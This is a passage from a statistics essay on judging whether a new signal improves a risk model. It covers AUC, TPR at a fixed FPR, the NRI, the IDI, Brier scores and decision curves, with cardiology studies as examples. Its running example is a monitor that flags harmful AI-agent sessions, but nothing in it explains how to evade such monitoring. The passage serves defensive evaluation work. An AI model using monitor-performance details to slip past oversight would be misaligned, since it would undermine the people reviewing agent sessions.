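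Now add a signal with separation d₂. Let r be its correlation with the monitor's score within each class, meaning among harmful sessions and among harmless sessions taken separately. The monitor's score x₁ already accounts for part of the new signal x₂, and what remains is x₂ − r·x₁. This remainder is uncorrelated with x₁ within each class. Its mean differs between the classes by d₂ − r·d₁, and its variance is 1 − r². When two normal scores are uncorrelated, the best weighted sum of them has a squared separation equal to the sum of their squared separations. The combined separation D is therefore given by

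D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

which is the same as

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2·r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

The combined AUC is Φ(D / √2). The table applies this to three signals, each added to the monitor with an AUC of 0.85.

| Signal added | Its AUC alone | r | Combined AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.850 | 19.5% |
| Uncorrelated | 0.64 | 0 | 0.863 | 21.8% |
| Redundant | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.850 | 19.5% |
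| Suppressor | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.884 | 26.3% |

The uncorrelated signal has a separation of 0.5. In the 100,000 sessions, its z statistic would be about 15.7, almost the same as the password-file flag's, so any significance test would detect it. Adding it to the monitor would catch about 24 more of the 1,000 harmful sessions with the same 990 false alarms.

The redundant signal is better than the uncorrelated one when used alone, but it adds nothing to the monitor's score. Because d₂ = r·d₁, the signal is conditionally independent of harm given that score. An engineer could get such a signal by training a second classifier on much the same features as the first.

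The signal in the last row adds more than either of the others, even though it can't tell harmful sessions from harmless ones by itself. Statisticians call this suppression. For example, suppose the monitor's score rises with session length because longer sessions contain more commands that might look suspicious, and that harmful and harmless sessions are equally long on average. Length alone is then useless, but a model that includes it can subtract its effect from the monitor's score, which removes noise and makes harmful sessions stand out more clearly. The gain depends on the correlation between length and score staying the same, so a change in how the company uses its agents could eliminate it.

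Ranking the three signals by their AUC alone exactly reverses their order of usefulness. A team that screens candidate signals one at a time and keeps the best performers could end up with several that duplicate what it already has.

### Smaller gains over a stronger baseline

Because the formula adds squares, the same signal increases the separation less when the baseline is better. A signal with a separation of 0.5 raises D by 0.5 if the baseline's D is 0, but by only 0.083 if the baseline's D is 1.466. The next table shows the effect of adding the uncorrelated signal to monitors of different quality.

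| AUC of baseline | AUC with signal | Baseline TPR at 1% FPR | TPR with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.638 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.736 | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 0.85 | 0.863 | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.954 | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 83.2% | 84.2% |

As the baseline improves, the gain in AUC shrinks from 0.138 to about 0.001, but the gain in detections at an FPR of 1% stays at around 2 percentage points until the baseline is nearly perfect. A better monitor's ROC curve is already close to the top of the plot, which leaves little area to gain, but the monitor may still miss half of the harmful sessions at a strict cut-off.

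Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, simulated data on 1,000 people with one continuous baseline predictor and one new risk factor. They fitted logistic regressions with and without the new factor, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of several thousand scenarios. Every measure of accuracy they tried, including the AUC and the IDI, improved less when the baseline was better. The gains grew with the new factor's odds ratio and, for yes-or-no factors, with how many people had it. Making the factor more common made little difference at an odds ratio of 1.25, but a large one at an odds ratio of 5.

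Correlation with the baseline reduced the gains in these simulations. This is consistent with the suppressor example above because the two hold different quantities fixed. Austin and Steyerberg fixed the odds ratio after adjustment for the baseline and then raised the correlation. In the normal model, if β₂ is the logarithm of that adjusted odds ratio per standard deviation, the gain in squared separation is β₂² × (1 − r²), which falls as the correlation rises. The suppressor example instead fixes how well the signal performs alone, so the signal's adjusted association grows with the correlation. Two signals with the same adjusted odds ratio and the same p-value can therefore improve discrimination by different amounts.

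Austin and Steyerberg also tried a real example, using 8,635 patients hospitalized with acute heart failure. The new risk factor was whether a doctor had described the patient as frail. Adding it to a model that predicted death within 30 days from age alone raised the AUC from 0.636 to 0.641, and adding it to an established score based on ten characteristics raised the AUC from 0.753 to 0.754. Percentages can make such gains look better than they are. Frailty improved the age model by 0.8% on the AUC, but by 13% on the gap between the average predicted risks of patients who died and patients who survived, because that gap was only 0.023 before frailty was added.

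The gain from adding a predictor depends on the baseline model. Tzoulaki, Liberopoulos and Ioannidis reviewed studies that added risk factors to the Framingham score, and found the largest improvements where the Framingham score had performed worst. They suspected chance or bias. Austin and Steyerberg reply that the pattern would appear even in perfectly conducted studies. Either way, readers should check the baseline before judging the gain. *NT-proBNP Best Predictor of Cardiovascular Events and Cardiovascular Mortality in Secondary Prevention*, a study of very old people, found that adding NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.67. This is a large increase, but the traditional risk factors had done little better than chance, and the analysis covered only 282 people.

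An evaluator can also accidentally weaken a baseline by testing the new signal only on cases that the baseline has put in the same risk group. *Analyses within risk strata overestimate gain in discrimination* gives two examples in which the AUC gain was larger within every risk group than in the whole population, mainly because researchers used the same model to form the groups and as the baseline. In the normal model, the monitor's own AUC is close to 0.5 among sessions with nearly identical monitor scores, so the uncorrelated signal appears to add 0.14 in each group, although it adds 0.013 overall. The larger figure matters to a team that will use the signal only to rank sessions within one group, but it greatly overstates the improvement across all of the company's sessions.

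### Why doubling the risk hardly moves the curve

The normal model predicts small gains but doesn't show much about what happens to individual cases. Stern (2022) follows them through a worked example in the preprint *Why Risk Factors Minimally Change the ROC Curve AUC*. He starts with a distribution of ten-year risks of heart attack or stroke among American adults, based on the pooled cohort equations, a standard risk model in the United States. He then adds an imaginary factor that doubles the risk for the quarter of people who have it and is unrelated to anything already in the model.

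This test favors the new factor, since few real risk factors are so independent of the existing ones. People with the factor have an average risk of 11.3%, compared with 5.6% for everyone else, and any significance test on a reasonably large sample would detect the difference. But adding the factor raises the AUC only from 0.788 to 0.800.

Adding the factor to the model multiplies the estimated risk of everyone who has it by 1.6 and everyone else's by 0.8. Of the people previously at 5%, a quarter move up to 8% and the rest move down to 4%. Meanwhile, three quarters of the people at 6.25% and a quarter of those at about 3.1% move to 5%, so the number of people at 5% stays almost the same. This happens all along the scale, so the overall spread of risks barely widens.

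*Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) gives a formula for the AUC of a well-calibrated model that uses only the distribution of risk in the whole population. That distribution is enough because it determines how risk is distributed among both future patients and non-patients. For example, of every 100 people at 8% risk, about 8 will become patients and 92 will not. To separate the two groups better, a new factor has to move more people towards very high or very low risk.

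Many people would still get different treatment advice. At a threshold of 7.5% for prescribing statins, 3.7% of the population moves above the threshold and 5.4% moves below it. Stern regards this as largely compensatory shuffling, but it does bring some benefit, because the people who move up now have risks of 7.5% to 12%, while those who move down have risks of 6% to 7.5%. Stern's distribution implies that, in a population of 100,000, about 350 future patients would move up and about 360 would move down. Doctors would therefore reach almost the same number of future patients while treating about 1,700 fewer people, a reduction of 5%. That is worth having if the factor is cheap to measure, but it is much less than "doubles the risk" suggests.

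### Three heart biomarkers in 164,054 people

The largest test of these ideas with real markers comes from research on heart disease. *Prognostic Value of Cardiovascular Biomarkers in the Population* (Neumann, Twerenbold and colleagues, 2024) pooled 28 studies from 12 countries. The participants had no history of cardiovascular disease when they gave blood. Over a median follow-up of 11.8 years, 17,211 of them had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by narrowed arteries. The baseline model contained the usual risk factors, including age, sex, smoking, cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure. To avoid overstating the models' performance, the researchers predicted outcomes in each study using models fitted only to the other studies.

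All five biomarkers were significantly associated with these events after adjustment for the usual risk factors. The hazard ratios, which compare event rates, ranged from 1.13 to 1.21 per standard deviation. The best combination was troponin I (which indicates damage to the heart muscle), NT-proBNP, and C-reactive protein (which indicates inflammation). Among people under 65, it raised the AUC for events within ten years from 0.812 to 0.819.

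Wilson uses this result to explain to doctors why a significant marker may not help them predict, but he presents it as the result for the whole study. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUC rose nearly four times as much, from 0.632 to 0.660. One likely reason is that age and the other usual risk factors discriminate much less well among older people, so the baseline was weaker. NT-proBNP was also more strongly associated with events in that group. For all ages together, the gain was 0.009 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.012), so the improvement is small but almost certainly real.

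The normal model predicts a gain of about this size. If a hazard ratio of 1.21 is treated as an adjusted odds ratio, it adds at most about 0.003 to a baseline AUC of 0.812. NT-proBNP, the marker with that hazard ratio, added 0.005 across all ages. For heart failure, its hazard ratio was 1.62, and it added 0.027 to the AUC at ten years and 0.040 at one year. Wilson wonders whether the one-year figure reflects prediction, because the marker may have detected people who already had undiagnosed heart failure. That doubt is reasonable at one year, but undiagnosed disease is a less convincing explanation for a gain that persists at ten years.

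Wilson attributes the small gains mainly to redundancy. Smoking, diabetes and blood pressure already carry information about a person's NT-proBNP, so measuring it adds less than its association with disease would suggest. The pooled study offers some support for this. When Neumann and colleagues removed age from the baseline, the three markers together added 0.031 to the AUC instead of 0.009, so the markers apparently duplicate some of the information in age.

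The markers also overlap with one another. *Head-to-Head Comparison of the Incremental Predictive Value* followed 2,193 patients who already had coronary artery disease. Troponin I, C-reactive protein and NT-proBNP each predicted death or a heart attack after adjustment for the usual risk factors, with hazard ratios of 1.39, 1.41 and 1.64. After further adjustment for the other two markers, only NT-proBNP remained significant. In the much larger pooled study, all three remained significant when analysed together, although the hazard ratio for troponin I fell from 1.13 to 1.07.

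### Is the AUC too insensitive?

Critics such as Cook argue instead that if one strong risk factor after another barely changes the AUC, the problem may be the AUC itself. A good example is the pooled heart study, where the three biomarkers changed the AUC about as much as systolic blood pressure and the use of blood pressure drugs did. A researcher who required a large increase in AUC might have excluded blood pressure too, and few doctors would accept a heart risk model without it.

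Stern replies that the regression and the AUC measure different things and shouldn't be expected to agree. A regression compares the risk of people with and without a factor, while the AUC compares people who go on to have the disease with people who don't. The benefit of using a model to choose whom to treat depends on how far it spreads out people's risks. If a factor hardly changes that spread, a small change in AUC accurately reflects a small gain. Blood pressure is also worth measuring because doctors can lower it, regardless of how well it ranks patients.

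The reply is convincing for signals like the uncorrelated one above. Its AUC gain of 0.013 looks negligible, and it adds only a modest 24 detections per 1,000 harmful sessions. But a flag with almost the same AUC gain can be much more useful. Suppose a flag fires on 10% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, independently of the monitor's score within each class. Its AUC alone is 0.55. If reviewers put every flagged session at the top of the queue and order the rest by the monitor's score, the combined AUC is 0.864, almost exactly the same as with the uncorrelated signal. At an FPR of 1%, however, the TPR rises from 19.5% to 26.6%. This adds 71 detections per 1,000 harmful sessions, about three times as many as the uncorrelated signal does.

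Even Wilson's marker looks better by this measure than its AUC of 0.5024 suggests. At the scenario's base rate, a flag with the same TPR and FPR would mark 5 harmful sessions and about 12 harmless ones. A company could hardly rely on it as its only defence, but reviewing about 17 sessions to find 5 harmful ones takes far less work per catch than using the password-file flag, which raises 40 false alarms for each harmful session it catches.

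### What the AUC leaves out

These examples are possible because the AUC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%. A company with 99,000 harmless sessions would never choose an FPR of 50%, because it would mean 49,500 false alarms, but that part of the curve counts as much as any other. The region below an FPR of 1%, where a team with a small alarm budget has to work, makes up one hundredth of the plot's area. Pepe and colleagues suggest that comparing ROC curves over the relevant range of FPRs is probably more appropriate for screening. When the alarm budget is known, an evaluator can compare the TPRs at the FPR it allows, as Pepe and colleagues did with the pancreatic cancer markers. This comparison needs more data than comparing AUCs does. In a test set of 1,000 harmless sessions, an FPR of 0.1% is a single false alarm, so the cut-off depends on one or two unusual sessions.

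The AUC also doesn't account for the harm a missed incident causes or the resources a flag uses. It gives a missed deletion of a customer's database the same weight as a missed deletion of a temporary file, and it leaves out reviewers' time. A flag that needs an expensive second model to read every session can have the same AUC as one that searches the logs for a file name. Reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR doesn't solve this, because someone still has to weigh these factors to choose the FPR.

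AUC also doesn't measure calibration. Cook's model, for example, has an AUC of 1 but badly wrong probabilities. If a company blocks every session with a predicted risk above 20%, a model that understates each risk by a factor of ten will rate a 90% risk as 9% and let the session through, however good its AUC.

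## The case for counting reclassified cases

The main argument for the reclassification view is that people usually act on a risk score by category. Suppose the company lets a session pass if its estimated risk is below 2%, sends it to a reviewer if the risk is between 2% and 20%, and blocks it above 20%. If a new signal triples a session's risk from 0.2% to 0.6%, the company still lets the session pass, but if the signal triples the risk from 10% to 30%, the company blocks the session instead of sending it to a reviewer.

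Cook made this argument about heart disease in 2007. A marker that triples a patient's ten-year risk from 1% to 3% has no clinical importance, but one that triples it from 8% to 24% would have changed the treatment that American guidelines recommended at the time. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores. Two people at 1.0% and 1.1% affect it as much as two people at 5% and 20%, if they are equally far apart in the ranking.

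### Reclassification tables

An analyst builds a reclassification table by sorting the same cases into risk categories twice, with and without the new signal, and counting the cases in each combination. Cook did this for 26,901 women in the Women's Health Study, which followed them for about ten years. Adding HDL cholesterol to a model with age, blood pressure, smoking and total cholesterol raised the AUC only from 0.77 to 0.78, but it moved 1,920 women to a different category, including about a third of those whose estimated risk had been between 5% and 20%.

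Cook then checked whether the new categories were more accurate. For example, 291 women moved up from the 5–10% category to the 10–20% category, and 14.7% of them developed cardiovascular disease, so the group's rate fell within the new range. By this test, the new category was more accurate for all but 6 of the 1,920 women who changed category. When Cook added a random number to the model instead, only about 1% of the women in each category changed category, and roughly half of those changes were improvements.

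Pencina and colleagues didn't think this was an objective test. Suppose 100 people move from the 10–20% category to the one above 20%, and 25 of them later have a heart attack. Pencina and colleagues say the new model improved the placement of those 25 but not of the other 75, who should have stayed where they were.

This objection is stronger for finished sessions than for forecasts. If the 100 cases are finished sessions, 25 contained harm and 75 did not, and a reviewer could find out which. But if they are patients who each have a true risk of 25%, nobody could know in advance which would fall ill, and "above 20%" is the correct category for all 100. Judging each reclassification by the patient's outcome counts 75 of these correct estimates as mistakes.

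### The net reclassification improvement

Pencina and colleagues' own measure, the NRI, looks at harmful and harmless cases separately:

NRI = [P(up | harmful) − P(down | harmful)] + [P(down | harmless) − P(up | harmless)]

P(up | harmful) is the share of harmful cases that the new model puts in a higher category than the baseline did, and the other terms are defined the same way. The NRI ranges from −2 to 2.

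They also tested it on HDL cholesterol, using data from 3,264 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 183 of whom had a first coronary event within ten years. Each cell of the table shows how many people had an event, followed by how many did not.

| Risk without HDL | Below 6% with HDL | 6–20% with HDL | Above 20% with HDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 39 / 1,959 | 15 / 142 | 0 / 0 |
| 6–20% | 4 / 148 | 87 / 703 | 14 / 31 |
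| Above 20% | 0 / 1 | 3 / 25 | 21 / 72 |

Among people who had an event, 29 moved up and 7 moved down, a net improvement of 22 out of 183, or 12%. Among the 3,081 others, 174 moved down and 173 moved up, a net improvement of one person. The NRI was 0.121 (p < 0.001), and the AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.774 (p = 0.092). Pencina and colleagues concluded that using the NRI had revealed an improvement that researchers could miss if they relied only on the AUC, but they still wanted the AUC to be the first criterion.

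The difference between these p-values is weak evidence for the NRI. The AUC's p-value came from a DeLong test, which is far too conservative for comparing nested models. HDL also had a p-value below 0.001 in the regression, so the NRI wasn't needed to show that HDL carries information.

The NRI is also easy to misread as the share of people whom the new model classifies better. In the Framingham data, 203 people moved in the right direction and 180 in the wrong one, a net gain of 23 people out of 3,264, or 0.7%. The NRI is much larger because it gives the 183 people with events the same total weight as the 3,081 without.

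At a low base rate, this weighting can hide a serious loss. Suppose a signal moves a net 10% of harmful sessions up a category, but also a net 5% of harmless ones. The NRI is +0.05, but in the company's 100,000 sessions the signal has correctly raised a net 100 harmful sessions and wrongly raised a net 4,950 harmless ones. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, note that Kerr and colleagues found scenarios in which the sum hides a loss of this kind, and that Pepe prefers to interpret the two parts separately. Cook agrees in her 2018 review that researchers should always report both parts. Readers can then decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch one harmful session.

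If there are only two categories, the two parts of the NRI are the increase in the TPR (the net share of harmful cases that move up) and the decrease in the FPR (the net share of harmless cases that move down).

### How the choice of categories changes the result

Reanalysing the Framingham table with one cut-off instead of two roughly halves the NRI, although the people and the models are the same. With a cut-off at 20%, HDL raises the TPR from 13.1% to 19.1% and the FPR from 3.2% to 3.3%, so the NRI is 0.058. With a cut-off at 6%, the TPR rises from 70.5% to 76.5% and the FPR falls from 31.8% to 31.6%, so the NRI is 0.062. A researcher who wanted a more impressive result could therefore add categories. Pencina and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice, and Cook advises researchers to fix the categories in advance, ideally at the points where treatment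 changes.

With three or more categories, the NRI also counts every upward move equally. When a new signal wrongly moves a harmless session up from "pass", the NRI counts the same error whether the session moves to "review", which wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, or to "block", which makes a customer lose their work. Some researchers weight each move by the number of categories it crosses, but Cook finds that this usually makes little difference unless many cases move by two or more categories.

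Another way to overstate the improvement is to calculate the NRI only for people in the middle category, where doctors are least sure what to do. In the Framingham table, 14 of the 105 people with events in that category moved up and 4 moved down. Of the 882 without events, 148 moved down and 31 moved up. The NRI for the middle category is therefore 0.228, nearly twice the overall figure. It is higher mainly because it leaves out the 142 people without events who moved up into the middle category from below.

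Cook warns that an NRI calculated in this way can be large and statistically significant even when the changes are random. Within the middle category, harmful cases tend to be closer to the top and harmless ones closer to the bottom. Small random changes in risk therefore push a larger share of the harmful cases over the upper boundary and a larger share of the harmless ones over the lower boundary. When the full range of risk is included, cases moving into the middle category cancel this out. Statisticians have a correction, but it needs data from the full range. A company that tried a new signal only on the sessions its monitor sent to reviewers would have the same problem and lack the data to correct it.

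If there are no natural categories, researchers can use a single cut-off at the base rate. Cook says this version has good statistical properties but may not match any real decision. In the Women's Health Study, where the average ten-year risk was about 3%, this cut-off would label about 28% of the women as high risk.

### Counting every change in risk

Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg (2011), in *Extensions of net reclassification improvement calculations to measure usefulness of new biomarkers*, offer a version without categories, which they consider more objective and easier to compare across studies. It counts any change in predicted risk, however small. If r₀ is the predicted risk from the baseline and r₁ is the predicted risk with the new signal,

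category-free NRI = [P(r₁ > r₀ | harmful) − P(r₁ < r₀ | harmful)] + [P(r₁ < r₀ | harmless) − P(r₁ > r₀ | harmless)]

If the company has no monitor, the baseline gives every session a 1% risk. The password-file flag then raises the risk for 25% of harmful sessions and lowers it for 75%, which contributes −0.50 to the category-free NRI. It lowers the risk for 90% of harmless sessions and raises it for 10%, which contributes +0.80. The NRI is the sum, 0.30. It would be the same at any base rate, which makes studies easier to compare.

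But the category-free NRI gives a rise from 1.00% to 1.01% the same weight as a rise from 1% to 90%. It also doesn't account for how good the baseline is. For example, the uncorrelated signal from the previous section has a mean of 0 in harmless sessions and 0.5 in harmful ones. If the models are calibrated, a signal value above 0.25 raises a session's estimated risk. The signal exceeds 0.25 in 59.9% of harmful sessions and 40.1% of harmless ones, regardless of the monitor's score. The category-free NRI is therefore 0.39 whether the monitor has an AUC of 0.50 or 0.99, although the signal raises the AUC by 0.138 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

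Cook cites later work by Pencina that reached a similar conclusion. For normally distributed signals, the category-free NRI follows the odds ratio and measures association rather than improvement in the model. For other signals, it can behave erratically.

### The integrated discrimination improvement

The IDI also avoids categories, but it takes account of how far each risk moves. Pencina and colleagues derive it from the NRI by replacing each +1 for an upward move and −1 for a downward move with the actual change in predicted risk:

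IDI = mean of (r₁ − r₀) in harmful cases − mean of (r₁ − r₀) in harmless cases

Collecting the terms for each model gives

IDI = (mean r₁ in harmful cases − mean r₁ in harmless cases) − (mean r₀ in harmful cases − mean r₀ in harmless cases)

Each bracket is a model's discrimination slope, the gap between the average risks it assigns to harmful and harmless cases. The IDI is therefore the change in that slope.

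"Integrated" refers to an average over cut-offs. Any cut-off below 0.30 will flag a session with a predicted risk of 0.30, and those cut-offs make up 30% of the range from 0 to 1. Averaged over all harmful sessions, the mean predicted risk is therefore equal to the average TPR across every possible cut-off:

mean predicted risk in harmful cases = ∫₀¹ TPR(u) du

where u is the cut-off. By the same reasoning, the mean predicted risk in harmless cases is the average FPR. The IDI is the increase in average TPR minus the increase in average FPR. In the Framingham data, HDL raised the average TPR from 0.120 to 0.128 and left the average FPR almost unchanged, at 0.057. The IDI was 0.009, with a p-value of 0.008.

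Now suppose that a new signal raises the company's mean predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.25 in harmful sessions and lowers it from about 0.0081 to 0.0076 in harmless ones. Then

IDI = (0.25 − 0.0076) − (0.20 − 0.0081) ≈ 0.05

Nearly all of this comes from the harmful sessions. If both models are calibrated, each model's predicted risks must add up to 1,000, the actual number of harmful sessions. The total for harmful sessions rises by 50, so the total for harmless sessions must fall by 50, an average of only 0.0005 for each of the 99,000.

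The practical value of an IDI of 0.05 is hard to judge. Suppose the baseline assigns a 20% risk to 5,000 sessions, including all 1,000 harmful ones, and zero risk to the rest. A "clearing" signal might show that 1,000 of the 4,000 harmless sessions are safe, which raises the risk in the remaining group to 25%. A "confirming" signal might identify 77 of the harmful sessions with certainty, which lowers the risk in the remaining group to 18.75%. Both signals have an IDI of 0.05. For a team that reviews every session above 10%, the clearing signal shortens the queue from 5,000 sessions to 4,000, while the confirming signal leaves it unchanged. But only the confirming signal would let the team block 77 harmful sessions automatically.

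The IDI also varies with the base rate. Used alone, the password-file flag has an IDI of 0.0024 when 1% of sessions are harmful, 0.020 when 10% are, and 0.039 when half are, with the same TPR and FPR each time. An evaluator who tested it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions would report an IDI 16 times as high as in real use. Cook says IDI values are typically low and difficult to interpret. She mentions an alternative, the relative IDI, which divides the IDI by the baseline's slope. In the 1% example this is 0.05 / 0.19, or about 26%, but such percentages can mislead, as the frailty study showed.

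### How exaggerated scores raise the IDI

A more serious criticism is that a model can improve its IDI by giving worse probabilities. Suppose a monitor scores 1,100 sessions, of which 200 are harmful. It gives a risk of 0.10 to 800 sessions (80 harmful and 720 harmless) and 0.40 to the other 300 (120 harmful and 180 harmless). These scores are perfectly calibrated. Changing 0.10 to 0.05 and 0.40 to 0.70 would raise the IDI without adding any information.

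| | Calibrated scores | Exaggerated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score in harmful sessions | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Mean score in harmless sessions | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Discrimination slope | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.131 | 0.157 |

The IDI is +0.14. The ROC curve hasn't changed, because the sessions are still in the same order. The Brier score has become worse. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for a harmful session and 0 for a harmless one, so lower is better. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) lists it among the traditional measures of overall performance. As probabilities, the exaggerated scores are worse than giving all 1,100 sessions the average risk of 18.2%, which needs no monitor and has a Brier score of 0.149.

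The category-free NRI does no better than the IDI on this example, with a value of +0.80. The categorical NRI depends on the cut-offs. With a single cut-off of 50%, it is +0.40, but with the company's cut-offs of 2% and 20%, it is zero because no session changes category.

Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers*, advise researchers not to rely on the IDI or the NRI for this reason: poorly calibrated models may appear to be better. Cook explains the problem in terms of proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the risk they really believe. The Brier score is proper. If a session's true risk is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected squared error is

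p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q equals p. The discrimination slope works differently. With a base rate of b, the session's expected contribution to the slope is proportional to q × (p − b). If the true risk is above the base rate, the contribution keeps growing as q rises, so the best report is 1. If the true risk is below the base rate, the best report is 0. A forecaster who wanted the highest possible IDI would therefore describe every above-average risk as a certainty and every below-average risk as impossible. In the example, this would raise the IDI to 0.28 and worsen the Brier score to 0.236.

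### Useless signals that appear to help

Evaluators seldom exaggerate scores on purpose, but overfitted models tend to give risks that are too extreme. Adding a useless signal can cause overfitting, and the category-free NRI is especially vulnerable because it doesn't account for the size of each change. If the model with the useless signal gave risks of 0.099 and 0.401 instead of 0.10 and 0.40, the category-free NRI would still be +0.80. Testing on fresh sessions wouldn't prevent this, because the fitted model would make the same tiny changes there.

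Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that the NRI can be positive for an uninformative marker when the risk model is wrong. They conclude that a large NRI may show only that a model fits poorly. A poor fit can't inflate measures based on the ROC curve, net benefit or the Brier score in this way. Enserro and Miller credit Kerr and colleagues with showing that the category-free NRI can be very large for a useless marker.

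Supporters of the measures reply that researchers should calibrate their models before comparing them. According to Enserro and Miller, Leening and colleagues argue that Hilden and Gerds's example doesn't apply to models fitted by maximum likelihood, because such models automatically predict the right average risk.

This is only a partial answer, because scores with the right average can still produce a false gain. Scores of 0.05 and 0.533 in the example would predict the correct number of harmful sessions, 200, but the IDI would still be +0.07 and the Brier score, at 0.138, would still be worse than with the original scores. Maximum likelihood also guarantees the right average only in the training data, and false gains can occur in new data.

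A fuller recalibration works better. The evaluator takes cases with known outcomes and fits

log odds of harm = a + c × log odds of the predicted risk

then replaces each predicted risk with the fitted one. In the example, this turns 0.05 back into 0.10 and 0.70 back into 0.40, and the IDI returns to zero. A curve with only two coefficients can't correct every error in a model, however, and Hilden and Gerds argue that recalibration may not solve all the problems.

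Whether to recalibrate depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Cook notes Leening and colleagues' advice that recalibration may be necessary to find out what a single marker contributes to discrimination in a new population. An evaluator comparing two different prediction models, she says, should judge their calibration too. A company choosing between two vendors' monitors should therefore test them as delivered, unless it plans to recalibrate whichever one it buys.

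If both models are calibrated, the IDI has a sound interpretation. It equals the improvement in the Brier score divided by b × (1 − b), the Brier score from giving every case the base rate b. In the 1% example, the clearing signal lowers the Brier score from 0.0080 to 0.0075. Dividing the 0.0005 difference by 0.0099 gives 0.05, which is the IDI. Cook calls the IDI "asymptotically proper" because of this relationship. But in that case an evaluator could instead report the scaled Brier score, which would also show any calibration error.

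### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Pencina and colleagues supplied formulas for testing whether the NRI and IDI differ from zero. The IDI test divides the IDI by a standard error calculated as if each person's change in predicted risk were independent of the others. The changes aren't independent, for the same reason as in the DeLong test. According to Enserro and Miller, Kerr and colleagues found in simulations that the formula underestimates the standard error and that the IDI of a useless marker doesn't follow the normal distribution the test assumes.

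McKeague and Qian, whom Enserro and Miller also cite, found that the distribution of the category-free NRI can even have two peaks. A possible explanation appears in the 1,100 sessions, where a fitted model that makes the scores slightly more extreme has a category-free NRI of +0.80 and one that makes them slightly less extreme has −0.80, with no values in between.

The usual remedy is the bootstrap. An analyst resamples the data with replacement many times, keeping the original sample size, and calculates the measure in each sample. The percentile version takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

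Enserro and Miller compared methods for calculating confidence intervals for the change in AUC, the IDI and both kinds of NRI. Their simulations covered two event rates, two sample sizes and several effect sizes, for both yes-or-no outcomes and time-to-event data. Intervals based on the normal distribution were appropriate only when the new marker had a strong effect. The percentile bootstrap was the most reliable, with reasonable coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) and the shortest intervals in nearly every scenario. The bootstrap helps most with weak signals, where researchers most need to know whether a small gain is real. But it can't correct a misleading measure, so bootstrapping the exaggerated scores would only give a more reliable interval around an IDI of 0.14.

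Reporting harmful and harmless cases separately also complicates the confidence intervals. In *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement*, Mühlenbruch, Kuxhaus and colleagues (2015) added family history to a German diabetes risk score and studied 21,846 people, of whom 727 developed diabetes. With five risk categories, the net improvement was 6.2% among people who developed diabetes (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 10.2%) and 3.8% among the rest (3.2% to 4.4%). The first estimate is much less precise because so few people developed diabetes. Harmful sessions are usually rare too, so estimates for them will tend to be less precise as well.

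Mühlenbruch and colleagues then plotted the two estimates together, with an ellipse showing which pairs of values were compatible with the data. True improvements of 2% and 3.5% fell inside the ellipse, even though the separate interval for people with diabetes excluded 2%. The ellipse allows a wider range for each value because it has to cover both at once. It could help a company that requires a minimum improvement in both detections and false alarms. However, Mühlenbruch and colleagues calculated it from standard-error formulas, so it may be unreliable for weak signals.

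### How researchers use these measures now

The NRI and IDI remain common in medicine despite the criticisms. The systematic review *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* asks for one or the other, along with better discrimination, good calibration and a benefit to decisions, as evidence that a marker is useful. Very few of the studies it covers reported any of these. *Interpretable machine learning analysis of immune-inflammatory biomarkers for predicting no-reflow*, a study of heart attack patients, uses the DeLong test, the category-free NRI and the IDI to judge what 15 blood indices and a white-cell count add to a clinical model.

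In *Interpreting Incremental Value Offered by New Predictors*, Pencina instead recommends, like Vickers and colleagues, testing a new predictor with a likelihood ratio test first and then looking at the size of the improvement. Cook also starts with the test, then recommends plotting predicted against observed risk for each model and, where relevant categories exist, publishing the reclassification table. She accepts the IDI if the models are well calibrated, but warns that the category-free NRI may mislead.

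## The case for judging decisions at a threshold

Decision analysts judge a flag by the actions it triggers. They consider a flag worth having if those actions do more good than harm, compared with what people would do without it.

In 2006, Vickers and Elkin turned this idea into a practical method called decision curve analysis. According to *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023), close to 2,000 papers a year mention the method in their abstracts. Vickers also defends the single significance test, but he then uses the decision curve to judge whether a signal is worth using.

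### From a threshold to net benefit

Anyone who acts on a risk score needs to know how high a risk justifies the action. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold from two quantities. Let B be the gain from reviewing a harmful session and C the loss from reviewing a harmless one. If a session has a probability p of being harmful, reviewing it has an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The threshold t is the risk at which the two are equal, so that acting and not acting are equally good:

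t × B = (1 − t) × C

Rearranging gives

C / B = t / (1 − t), or t = C / (B + C)

Suppose a review takes ten minutes, and catching a harmful session saves 210 minutes of repair work. B is then 200 minutes and C is 10, so one catch makes up for the time lost to 20 false alarms. The threshold is 10/210, or about 4.8%, and the company should review any session with a higher risk.

Over n sessions, a flag with TP true positives and FP false positives yields a total of TP × B − FP × C. Dividing by n gives the average per session, and dividing by B expresses it in catches:

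net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

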